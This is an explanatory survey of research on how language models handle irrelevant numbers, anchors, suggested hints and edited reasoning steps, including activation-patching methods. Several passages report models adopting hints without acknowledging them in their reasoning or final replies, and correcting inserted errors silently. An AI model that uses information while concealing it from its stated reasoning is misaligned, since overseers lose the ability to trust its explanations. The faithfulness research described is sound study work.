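One question given to o3 asks how many of Scotland's 220 castles are both ruined and unmanned, and the sentences added to it describe a payment plan and four people with paintball guns. o3 correctly worked out 44 castles, then calculated the total cost of the payment plan, $3,350, and counted the guns.

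An irrelevant number seems to do more harm when it describes something closely related to the subject of the question. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali word problems and found the highest error rates, 46–94%, when the extra quantities described related people or objects. With standard prompts, the accuracy of one small Qwen model fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models did better but still lost 14 to 20 points, so the small losses seen with o3 and GPT-4o on GSM8K may not generalize to other languages or harder distractions.

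*Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined the model's attention, which determines how much the model draws on each part of the text. In problems with irrelevant figures, such as a cat's weight, attention to those figures was higher when the answer was wrong. This is consistent with the figures causing the mistakes, but a hard problem could also produce both the wrong answer and the extra attention.

### Anchoring

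In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a person's later estimate towards it. The number can affect the answer without appearing in it. For example, someone who would otherwise guess 1,000 may guess 1,800 after seeing 2,500.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, measured this in 11 models. For 60 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some number, the anchor. Then they asked for an estimate. They repeated this 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated the anchoring index:

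index = |median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor| / (high anchor − low anchor).

Suppose the anchors are 500 and 2,500, and a model's median estimates are 1,000 and 1,800. The index is 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

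| Model | Anchoring index | Average change after an arbitrary number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 0.32 | 8% |

The index somewhat overstates the effect because it leaves out the sign, so it also goes up when a model's estimates move away from the anchor or vary by chance.

These anchors may also be relevant to the answer. When someone asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords, it is reasonable to guess that the true number is near 2,500. The right-hand column avoids this problem by using prompts that said something like "The slot machine stopped on 114" before asking for the weight of a pelican. The models' answers changed less, as we would expect if part of the effect in the first test came from treating the anchor as information. But this column compares individual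 runs with and without the number, and two runs without it would also differ, so some of GPT-4o's 11% must be ordinary variation.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, has a design that separates information from mere exposure. The prompt attributes the same number either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable source. The two anchors are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the index uses natural logarithms, so that it measures proportional changes. If the truth is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. Estimates of 630 and 580 would give

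(ln 630 − ln 580) / (ln 900 − ln 400) ≈ 0.083 / 0.811 ≈ 0.10.

If the index is 0.10 for the random generator and 0.50 for the reliable source, the model mostly responds to the number as evidence. If it is 0.50 for both, the model is also following the random number, which gives no evidence about the answer. Jhang adds that a model can reasonably ignore both numbers if it can give the exact answer without them.

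Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They also put a slot-machine number before the question, but their control replaced it with a string of Xs of the same token length. The models chose from nine values, including the correct answer and both anchors, and the researchers averaged these values, weighted by each model's probabilities. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. At the average rates found across 100 questions, the low anchor would lower Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average by 4.8 days and the high anchor would raise it by 6.9 days. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts would be 2.1 and 0.8 days.

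The most convincing part of this result is that the answers went down after a small number and up after a large one in all four models tested. A change of wording might disturb the answers, but it wouldn't push them in opposite directions like this. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) likewise found mostly positive effects on answer probabilities in six open models, with large differences between models.

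Anchoring matters less for a question like the student's, where the model can calculate an exact answer. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which anchors had little effect on answers that models were confident in, even wrong ones, but shifted answers they were unsure of, even right ones. A model is unsure when it estimates the number of fjords, but usually not when it calculates ½ × 5 × 3².

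### Suggested answers

If the prompt includes a classmate's suggestion that the object falls 30 m, that is another number that shouldn't matter. Researchers have mostly used suggestions to study whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. They ask a question with and without a suggestion, select the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the suggestion.

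In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular option, and another was presented as information from unauthorized access to the system. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of the cases where it seemed to have relied on it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

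Anthropic later reported that its newer models used such hints much less, and in some settings essentially not at all. A 2026 replication with ten Claude models and twenty others found that every Claude model still followed such hints. The newer ones did so less often than the models in the original study, especially when the hint was wrong. When models followed a hint, they mentioned it more often if it was wrong.

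Part of that last difference arises because models sometimes correct themselves without help. A correct hint can change the answer only on a question that the model first got wrong, and when asked again with no hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 15% of the questions it had missed and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Counting such switches as effects of the hint adds many cases in which the reasoning never mentions it. Removing questions that a model could solve on a second attempt narrowed the gap between wrong and correct hints from 34 points to 19.

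The replication did not reproduce the figures for DeepSeek R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than in the original study, for no known reason, and its reasoning appeared far more faithful. Part of the difference in faithfulness comes from the choice of judge, the language model that decides whether the reasoning relies on the hint. With Claude 3 Opus, an older model, as the judge, the faithfulness result was close to the original.

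*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models and also found a much higher figure for R1, 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. The other models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Two ways of judging the same 10,276 responses produced overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, so these percentages depend on the judging method as well as the model.

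Young counted a hint as influential if the new answer differed from a single earlier answer and matched the hint, so some random changes would count too. With the weakest hints, which put the target answer first in the list, only 186 of 5,976 answers (3%) switched to the target, and random changes could account for many of them. Random changes matter little for the stronger hints, since the average rate of influence was between 20% and 45%, depending on the model.

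A user who sees only the final reply learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of influenced cases, but their final replies mentioned it in only 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its replies.

### From letters to numbers

The hints in these studies were letters, so a model could either adopt the hint or not. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash problems with numerical answers and no answer options. Each wrong hint was the correct answer multiplied by a random factor between 0.1 and 10, plus or minus up to 100. The prompt attributed the hint to the user's professor and gave it either as a number or as an arithmetic expression that the model had to work out. The table gives results for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers.

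| Hint | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o mentions hint | Gemini correct | Gemini mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | – | 68% | – |
| Correct number | 74% | 0% | 89% | 11% |
| Wrong number | 73% | 0% | 45% | 63% |
| Correct expression | 70% | 26% | 84% | 92% |
| Wrong expression | 52% | 21% | 31% | 89% |

A wrong number from the professor didn't lower GPT-4o's accuracy, but a wrong expression lowered it by about 16 points. Both lowered Gemini's accuracy. Gemini seldom mentioned a correct number when given one. On AIME problems it never did, yet the correct number raised its accuracy from 68% to 94%. The study scored only the 70 or so responses in the required format, but a rise of that size is very hard to explain unless the model used the hint without mentioning it.

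The percentages of mentions cover all responses, including those the hint didn't change, so GPT-4o's 0% for wrong numbers may mean that those numbers didn't affect its answers. The study also doesn't report how often the models gave the wrong number as their answer, so lower accuracy could reflect other mistakes as well as copying, as in the template studies.

Models sometimes adopt a suggested number without mentioning it, as they do with suggested letters. The rates don't carry over from letters to numbers, since Gemini's ranged from 11% to 92% when only the form and correctness of the hint changed. Numbers make a better test in one respect, because chance matches are rare, but they need more careful analysis because a model can move part of the way towards a suggested number, which it can't do with a letter.

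### Influence and use

An irrelevant number can change a model's answer without being used in the calculation. *Confidence Without Cause* makes the same distinction, and its torque problem shows why it matters. Qwen's answers took three different values as the torque of the other wrench changed. Two of the answers were 8, which is 0.4 × 20 with the angle left out. Another was 13.86, which is twice the correct answer and also what you get by using the tangent of 60° instead of the sine. None of these calculations uses the other wrench's torque, so it may have affected which mistake Qwen made without entering the arithmetic.

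Predicted targets can help tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the student gives g as 5 m/s² and asks how far an object falls in 3 seconds, and a classmate suggests either 30 or 40 m. The table gives four imaginary models' answers in metres.

| What the model does | No suggestion | Suggestion of 30 | Suggestion of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the suggestion | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Repeats it | 22.5 | 30 | 40 |
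| Moves a fifth of the way towards it | 22.5 | 24 | 26 |
| Starts to doubt the 5 and uses a remembered 9.8 | 22.5 | 44.1 | 44.1 |

The anchoring indices are 0, 1, 0.2 and 0. The last model therefore looks the same as the first if the tester compares only the two suggestions, even though any suggestion nearly doubles its answer. She needs the version with no suggestion to notice the effect. She also can't tell from an answer of exactly 30 whether the model copied the number or worked backwards from it to find steps that lead there, as Claude did with a cosine problem (discussed later with the other production models).

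A model can also calculate with a number that doesn't affect its answer. When o3 added up the payment plan, it used the $1,100 deposit and the nine instalments of $250, but its answer was still 44 castles. Changing the deposit to $1,200 would change a line of its working but not the answer.

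## Experiments that edit numbers in the written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can change a number there instead of in the prompt. The tester stops the model after a step, changes the value in that step, deletes anything that follows and lets the model continue. The altered value is then part of the model's input.

Suppose a baker fills 3 trays with 4 rolls each, adds 5 loose rolls and sells them all at $2 each. A model writes 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17 and 17 × 2 = 34. The tester then changes the 12 in the first step to 15. If the later steps depend on that number, the answer should become (15 + 5) × 2, or $40.

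| How the model continues after "3 × 4 = 15" | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 + 5 = 20, 20 × 2 = 40 | $40 | Followed the edit |
| "Wait, 3 × 4 is 12", then 17 and 34 | $34 | Repaired it openly |
| 12 + 5 = 17, 17 × 2 = 34 | $34 | Repaired it silently |
| 15 + 5 = 20, 20 × 2 = 34 | $34 | Followed it in the working but kept the old answer |

The keep rate combines the last three rows, so the tester also has to read the written reasoning to tell them apart. She also needs a noise baseline, which here means rewording the reasoning without changing its content. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a language model for this, with instructions to preserve all the information and the order of the steps.

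### The first experiments

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had another model rewrite one sentence of its written reasoning to contain a mistake. The first model then continued from there, and they checked whether its final answer had changed.

In one question, 30% of a population own at least one TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct share with at least four is 7.2%. When the 24% in the written reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper gives this as an example of choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer. In multiple-choice problems, the result of calculating with an edited number is often not among the options, so a changed answer is harder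 to interpret.

On average, 52% of answers changed on algebra problems and 7% on easy science questions. Some of the changes on algebra were probably noise, because the model sampled the rest of its working again and was right only 43% of the time even without the edit. In a second test, Lanham and colleagues cut the working short and asked for the answer immediately, which changed an average of 44% of answers on algebra and 2% on easy science. The model answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly with or without working, so it hardly needed the working there. On algebra, the working raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%.

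*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) built on an informal experiment from 2023 that dealt only with numbers. The earlier experiment changed one number in a model's written reasoning by up to 3 and let the model continue, and the answer often stayed the same.

The 2023 experiment also tried to measure how much each number contributed to later ones. Changing one number at a time can miss a contribution. Suppose the working contains 12 in three places, and the model reuses 12 as long as at least two copies are intact. Changing any single copy then has no effect, although the model depends on all three together. Shapley values, which come from game theory, share out the credit by averaging a number's contribution over every combination of the others:

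φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is how many numbers there are, and the sum runs over every set S of numbers without number i. The size of S is |S|, and v(S) is the result when only the numbers in S are intact, such as the probability that the model writes 12 again. In the example, a copy changes the result only when exactly one of the other two is intact. There are two such sets, each with a weight of 1/6, so each copy gets a Shapley value of 1/3.

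This method handles duplicate copies well, but a full calculation for ten numbers needs 1,024 versions of the text. Many of those versions are missing most of their numbers, so they don't look like anything the model would normally write.

### Copied numbers and calculated ones

Yee and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four collections of word problems, including GSM8K. They kept only problems that a model had solved with valid working, and they checked by hand that each edit should change the answer. For GPT-4, they compared three kinds of edit.

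| What they changed | Example | GPT-4 still gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A number copied from earlier text | 5 tons of grapes per acre becomes 7 | 95–99% |
| A newly calculated number | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 becomes 16 | 74–79% |
| A calculated number and its next copy | $100 + $25 = $125 becomes $123, twice | 26–54% |

GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number still appeared elsewhere in the text, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. An answer that stays the same after a copying error is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its written reasoning, because the model may have read the correct number from the question instead.

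In the last two examples, GPT-4's answer matched neither the original nor the target. In one, after the edit to 16, GPT-4 continued the number as 16.5 and answered $82.50. The original answer was $75 and the target was $80. To prevent this, the tester can include the word or punctuation mark that follows the number. In the other example, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen's $100, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. With Samantha's amount changed to $123, GPT-4 gave a total of $398, because it used $173 for Daisy, based on the edited amount, but went back to $125 for Samantha. The original total was $400 and the target was $396.

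The researchers then compared adding 1 to a calculated number with adding 101. They counted a repair as visible if the model commented on the error, redid the calculation or wrote the correct value straight after the wrong one. The table shows the results on GSM8K, as shares of all responses.

| Model | Add 1: visible repair | Add 1: silent repair | Add 101: visible repair | Add 101: silent repair |
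|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 28% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | 29% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered from large errors more often than small ones, and the size of the change also matters when editing prompts. Llama recovered from 32% of the small errors and 79% of the large ones. GPT-4 usually wrote out its corrections, while the other two models usually reached the correct answer with no explanation in the text.

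### Written values as program variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, propose that intermediate values in written reasoning are stored for later steps to use, like variables in a program. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on long multiplication. The model was almost always right when it wrote out its steps. Without them, it began to perform poorly when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. Reducing the written steps to numbers and symbols, without words such as "carry", hardly affected its accuracy.

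To test whether later steps used the stored values, the researchers changed one number in the working of four-digit problems and deleted everything after it. They simulated the correct continuation from the edited number and counted the edit as successful if the model's result matched. For example, the first step of 8,493 × 7 is 3 × 7 = 21, so the working records a carry of 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which matched the simulation.

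The most common reason for failure was that the model took a shortcut. In one problem, the model multiplied 7,967 by 1,000, and the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the product didn't. The model seems to have copied 7,967 instead of assembling the product from the digits it had just written. So a number can look like a step in the calculation even though the model never uses it.

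Edits succeeded more often on a second task, finding the route with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The working lists the best total for reaching each cell. But many of those totals don't affect the final answer, because the best route doesn't pass through their cells. In one of the paper's example grids, the second total is 20, and changing it to 25 leaves the correct final answer at 498. A model that didn't use the edited total would still match the simulation. The researchers randomly chose which values to edit, so such cases probably account for some of the higher success rate.

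The multiplication results are good evidence that the model used its written values, because it couldn't solve these problems without them. But it had trained on 90,000 correct solutions in a fixed format for each size of problem, so its training did little to teach it to check for mistakes. General-purpose models may behave differently, as GPT-4's frequent repairs suggest.

### Open and silent correction

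In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) studied how 12 open reasoning models respond to a whole passage of flawed reasoning. Their 7,186 items cover seven areas, including maths, code and legal decisions. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible passage that leads to a particular wrong answer, for instance through a calculation error. The researchers put this passage at the start of the tested model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with an ordinary run.

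A model counts as faithful on an item if it meets two conditions. First, its reasoning and answer must support the same conclusion in each run, unless the text identifies what was wrong with the earlier part. Second, the inserted passage must change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer. The researchers scored only items where the passage supported a conclusion different from the model's own, for the same reason that a predicted target must differ from the old answer.

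By this definition, 49.7% of the responses were unfaithful. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was faithful 73% of the time and the worst, Magistral-Small, 26%. On average, models were faithful 28% of the time for maths, 24% for code and 70% for legal decisions. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, including silent corrections, in which a model abandons the flawed conclusion without explanation. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix any error before it can finish a maths or code problem, while a legal argument can continue along several defensible lines.

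The 49.7% also includes corrections that the model explains, so it is not the rate of silent correction. Suppose the inserted passage says the baker earns $40, and the model writes "Wait, 3 × 4 is 12" and answers $34. The model has explained the correction, but its reasoning reaches the same conclusion and its answer is the same as in the ordinary run, so it fails the second condition and counts as unfaithful. Han and colleagues report that lack of influence caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, so such cases can account for only part of the total.

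The same problem complicates their comparison of two models before and after reinforcement learning. The share of faithful responses fell from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers attribute the drop to this training rewarding correct answers even when the reasoning doesn't support them. But a model that had simply become better at catching errors would also score lower.

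Studies also define correction differently. If a model reads 15 and continues with 12 without comment, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) counts this as self-correction, whereas Han and colleagues count a correction only if the text identifies the flaw. Rates of silent correction are therefore hard to compare across studies.

There is less evidence of this kind on closed models because their providers often prevent users from editing the reasoning. When Han and colleagues instead presented the flawed passage as part of a conversation, models often treated it as something the user had written, which makes the test more like the hint tests in the previous section.

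### Correcting a wrong step and corrupting a right one

Most of these experiments put an error into correct working. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) corrupted a model's intermediate result if it was right, but also corrected it if it was wrong. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule gives the answer from the intermediate result, so each edit determines exactly what the answer should become.

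In one task, the model traces a short Python program line by line, then gives its output. For example, a program adds 1 to its input to get y, then returns 2y. With an input of 3, y is 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change y to 7 in the trace, the output should be 14. In another task, the model marks a chemistry student's answer against a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In one case, a model marked too many items true and gave a grade of 6. When given the corrected checklist, which had two true items, the model changed the grade to 2.

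The table shows how often the answer matched the trace or checklist, before and after an edit of either kind.

| Model | Program, before | Program, after | Checklist, before | Checklist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26% | 26% | 44% | 26% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 27% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 17% | 83% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 70% | 77% |

The largest Qwen model was the best at giving answers that matched its own trace and the worst at following an edited one. Somov and colleagues suggest that the model can work out the output directly from the program's code, without the trace. The same model followed edited checklists well. Grading a student's answer without a checklist is much harder, and the models they tested that way gave the right grade only 27% of the time on average.

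The paper's main measure makes the models look somewhat worse than the table does. It takes the share of cases where the answer matched before the edit and subtracts the share where it matched both before and after. For Qwen3 32B on checklists, the gap is 10 points (85% − 75%), even though the model matched the edited checklists as often as its own. If its failures before and after the edit were independent, we would expect about 73% to match both times, so a gap this size can arise without any loss of faithfulness. The drop from 74% to 17% on programs is far too large to explain this way.

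Models generally followed corruptions more often than corrections, and Somov and colleagues conclude that it is easier to disrupt a right answer than to repair a wrong one. But they made the two kinds of edit on different problems. They could correct a step only where the model had got it wrong, so the corrections were probably made on harder problems, where the model was also more likely to make a later mistake. A fairer comparison would test both a right and a wrong value at the same step of the same problem.

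An answer can also miss its target because the model made a mistake while using the edited value. To rule this out, the researchers had models pass the trace or checklist to a tool that calculated the answer. In most cases, the gap fell below 3 points. The models could therefore read and copy the edited values, so their failures without the tool must have come from miscalculating or from bypassing the values. Somov and colleagues favour bypassing as the explanation for the Qwen models on programs. Measuring the keep rate would test this. After y changes from 4 to 7, an answer of 8 suggests that the model bypassed the trace, while an answer of 13 suggests an arithmetic mistake.

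The large Qwen model may have reasonably treated the edited trace as an error, but it still followed edited program traces no more than 17% of the time when told to treat the trace as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Similar instructions did raise Qwen3 32B's rate on a fact-checking task from 60% to 84%.

### Why both outcomes are ambiguous

If the baker's total changes to $40, the model used the 15 once it was in the text. This doesn't show that it used the 12 in the original run. The model may have reached $34 before it wrote any reasoning, then written steps to match. It could still use a new value when one is put in the text.

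*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) shows that inserted text can overturn an answer that a model could already give. The paper reports a test in which a model with 1.5 billion weights was stopped at 90 points where it would have answered correctly if asked straight away. At each point, a sentence was inserted saying that there had been an error and that the correct answer was some wrong value. When asked immediately afterwards, the model gave the inserted answer 64.4% of the time and the correct one 32.2% of the time. So a model can follow an edit even if it didn't need the original working.

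Training can also make models' answers more sensitive to edits in their working. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced steps in models' working with irrelevant facts and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. They then trained the models on examples where the replacement had disrupted the reasoning. On GSM8K, this increased the average drop for Qwen3-8B from 0.58 to 1.33 nats, with no significant change in accuracy. The model may have come to rely more on its working, or may just have become worse at ignoring irrelevant text.

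An answer that stays at $34 has at least three explanations, and each needs a different test.

| Why the answer might stay at $34 | How to test it | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalculated 12 from the question | Remove the 3 and 4 from the question and the working, leaving only "15 rolls on the trays" | The answer becomes $40 |
| It used another copy of the 12 | Change every copy to 15 | The answer becomes $40 |
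| It had the answer before it wrote any working | Ask for the answer before the first step | The answer is already $34 |

The first test makes recalculation impossible, but it also changes the problem. A tester who wants to leave the question unchanged can choose problems that the model can't solve without written working, as Zhu and colleagues did. The model might still recalculate a single easy step such as 3 × 4, so the tester should edit steps that are hard to calculate.

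The result of the second test can depend on whether the steps after the edit stay in place or the model rewrites them. Steps left in place may contain copies of the old value or results based on it, whereas a model that rewrites them can correct the error. Swaroop and colleagues measured both versions. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 0.59 nats when the model rewrote the later steps and by only 0.30 nats when they stayed in place, as we would expect if the old steps still supported the old answer. For Mistral 7B on another set of word problems, it fell by 1.04 nats with rewriting and 2.05 nats without, which suggests that this model undid some of the edit's effect when it rewrote the steps.

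The third test cuts the working short, as Lanham and colleagues did. If the model can't yet give $34, it hadn't settled on that answer by that point. If it can, the rest of the working may have been unnecessary, but the model might still have used it in the original run. Editing the text can't show whether it did, because every edit gives the model something new to read. Researchers can get closer to an answer by leaving the text alone and changing the values inside the network.

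## Experiments that intervene inside the network

A tester who has run a changed-value test has most of what she needs for activation patching. Suppose she has asked twice how far an object falls in 3 seconds, giving g as 9.8 in one question and 6.3 in the other. The correct answers are 44.1 m and 28.35 m. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that would work as follows for this pair.

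1. Run the 6.3 question and save the activations.
2. Choose a layer and a position in the text, such as layer 8 at the tokens of "6.3".
3. Run the 9.8 question, but overwrite the activations at "9.8" in layer 8 with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish, and check whether the answer is now 28.35 m.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If the answer becomes 28.35 m, the rest of the network took its value of g from those activations, even though the text still contains 9.8. If the answer stays at 44.1 m, the network may not use the stated number, or it may have copied the number to other positions before layer 8. An answer of 37 m would show only that the patch disturbed the calculation.

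The changed-value test supplies the two prompts, and also the target. As before, using 6.3 instead of 5 keeps the positions lined up.

Patching can only detect what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the network that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds the parts that deal with the language. In our pair, a remembered 9.8 would be the same in both runs, so copying it across would change nothing. To look for the remembered number, the tester could leave g out of both questions and set one on Earth and the other on the Moon. The targets would then be 44.1 m and 7.29 m.

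Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that patching every position in a layer has exactly the same effect as changing the input, provided that the prompts line up and each layer reads only from the one before. Everything after the patched layer then runs as it would have for the other prompt, so a researcher learns nothing new. She can learn more by patching only part of a layer, and the effects can be surprising. In one model, copying the activations at the two words that differed between a pair of film reviews moved the output about 20% further than changing the whole review did.

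### Telling calculation from copying

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to find where models do arithmetic. They asked GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same question with different numbers. They patched attention separately from the MLP blocks, which process the information at each position in the text.

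The parts of the network that mattered most were the earliest MLP block at the numbers, attention in the middle layers at the last token, and a group of MLP blocks around layer 20, also at the last token. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the last token, where the later MLP blocks combine them.

To check this, the researchers changed the numbers without changing the result, as in the trees problem earlier. For example, 25 + 7 and 14 + 18 both equal 32. Copying a component's activations from one question to the other should still have an effect if the component carries the two numbers, but almost none if it carries the result, because both questions have the same result. The table shows how much of the total effect of all MLP blocks, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from those in the second half of the network at the last token.

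| Model | Same result | Different result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 5.8% | 43.2% |
| GPT-J | 4.4% | 40.2% |
| LLaMA 7B | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Goat (LLaMA trained on arithmetic) | 7.4% | 33.5% |

The late MLP blocks therefore seem to carry the result. They mattered much less when GPT-J only had to copy a number, as in "Paul has 5 pens and 8 apples. How many apples does Paul have?" Their share was 8.7% for copying and 4.2% for questions about facts. In one late layer, the 400 most influential neurons for arithmetic overlapped by only 22–23% with those for copying, compared with a 50% overlap between arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words.

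This evidence distinguishes a copied number from a calculated one, which is hard to do from answers alone when the two are equal. But the results are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether the number in a single reply was copied or calculated. The models also answered immediately, without writing out their working, and most of the numbers were between 1 and 300.

### Numbers that are present but unused

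In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) first tried to read numbers from the activations without changing anything. They gave three open models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to estimate each number's logarithm. The estimates correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half fell within 1% of them. The first number remained readable at every later position in the question.

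That doesn't mean the model used it at those positions. In Mistral-7B on four-digit sums, patching the activations at words between and after the numbers had almost no effect, except at the last token. In the early layers, patching the digits changed the answer and patching the last token mostly didn't, but after layer 20 the pattern reversed.

The patches also showed that the model handled each digit separately. The table gives the results of patching layer 8 activations from a run in which the first number was 9999 into a run on 5678 + 1234.

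| Digits patched | Answer | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| All four | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

Every answer matches a predicted target exactly, which is strong evidence that the model adds the digits it was given. A tester therefore has to patch the whole number. If she copied only the last digit of 6.3 into the question with 9.8, a model like this one would presumably use 9.3 and answer 41.85 m.

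In a second experiment, the researchers pushed the activations in the direction that their probe associated with larger results. Doing this in layers 14 to 19 raised the answer in 73% of 1,000 problems. This is much weaker evidence than the digit patches because any larger number counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, the push changed the answer from 6455 to 12515, and the method gives no way to predict that particular number. Pushing the activations in the first six layers for the same sum produced gibberish.

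A model can encode a useful number and still fail at the task. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B puzzles about nested brackets. A probe recovered the depth of nesting from the activations 82% of the time, but the model got none of the puzzles right when it wrote out its working. Because a probe can show only that a number is available inside the network, testing whether the number affects the answer requires an intervention.

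### Swapping the variables of a procedure

Patching can also test whether a network calculates by a particular procedure. Causal abstraction is the claim that it does, with some part of the network representing each variable in the procedure. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think it adds the first two and then adds the third. If we run this procedure on (1, 2, 3) but replace the first sum with the one from (4, 5, 6), we get 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If some part of the network stores the first sum, copying that part's values from the network's run on (4, 5, 6) into its run on (1, 2, 3) should also give 12. The network's output should match the procedure's after the same swap for every other pair of inputs.

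The tester can use this to tell ½gt² from the average-speed method, which she can't do from final answers alone. The two methods have different intermediate values, so they predict different answers when those values are swapped. The table shows the predicted answers when she copies an intermediate value from a question with g = 5 and t = 4 into one with g = 9.8 and t = 3.

| Method | Intermediate value | Original | Copied | New answer |
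|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square the time, then multiply by ½g | t² | 9 | 16 | 78.4 m |
| Find the final speed, halve it, multiply by the time | gt | 29.4 | 20 | 30 m |

Without the swap, both methods give 44.1 m for the first question and 40 m for the second. An answer of 30 m after the swap would be good evidence for the average-speed method. But it is hard to find where the network stores the final speed, if it stores it at all. The more places she searches, the more likely she is to find a match by chance. Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks also had several procedures that passed such tests.

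Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. In the best-known study with numbers, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues told Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, to say yes only if a price fell within a given range, such as $1.30 to $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They then tested four procedures that would each solve the task perfectly.

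| Procedure and the variable swapped | Best swap accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check both limits; swap whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Check both limits; swap the result of either check | 86% |
| Compare the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range; swap the midpoint | 70% |
| Treat the range as one unit; swap the whole range | 72% |

For example, a swap could use two questions, one about whether a price of $1.50 is between $2 and $7 and one about whether a price of $9 is between $3 and $8. The answer to both is no. But $9 is above its lower limit, and copying that fact into the first question should change the answer to yes, because $1.50 is already below $7. The model can't have produced that yes by repeating the second question's answer, which is no.

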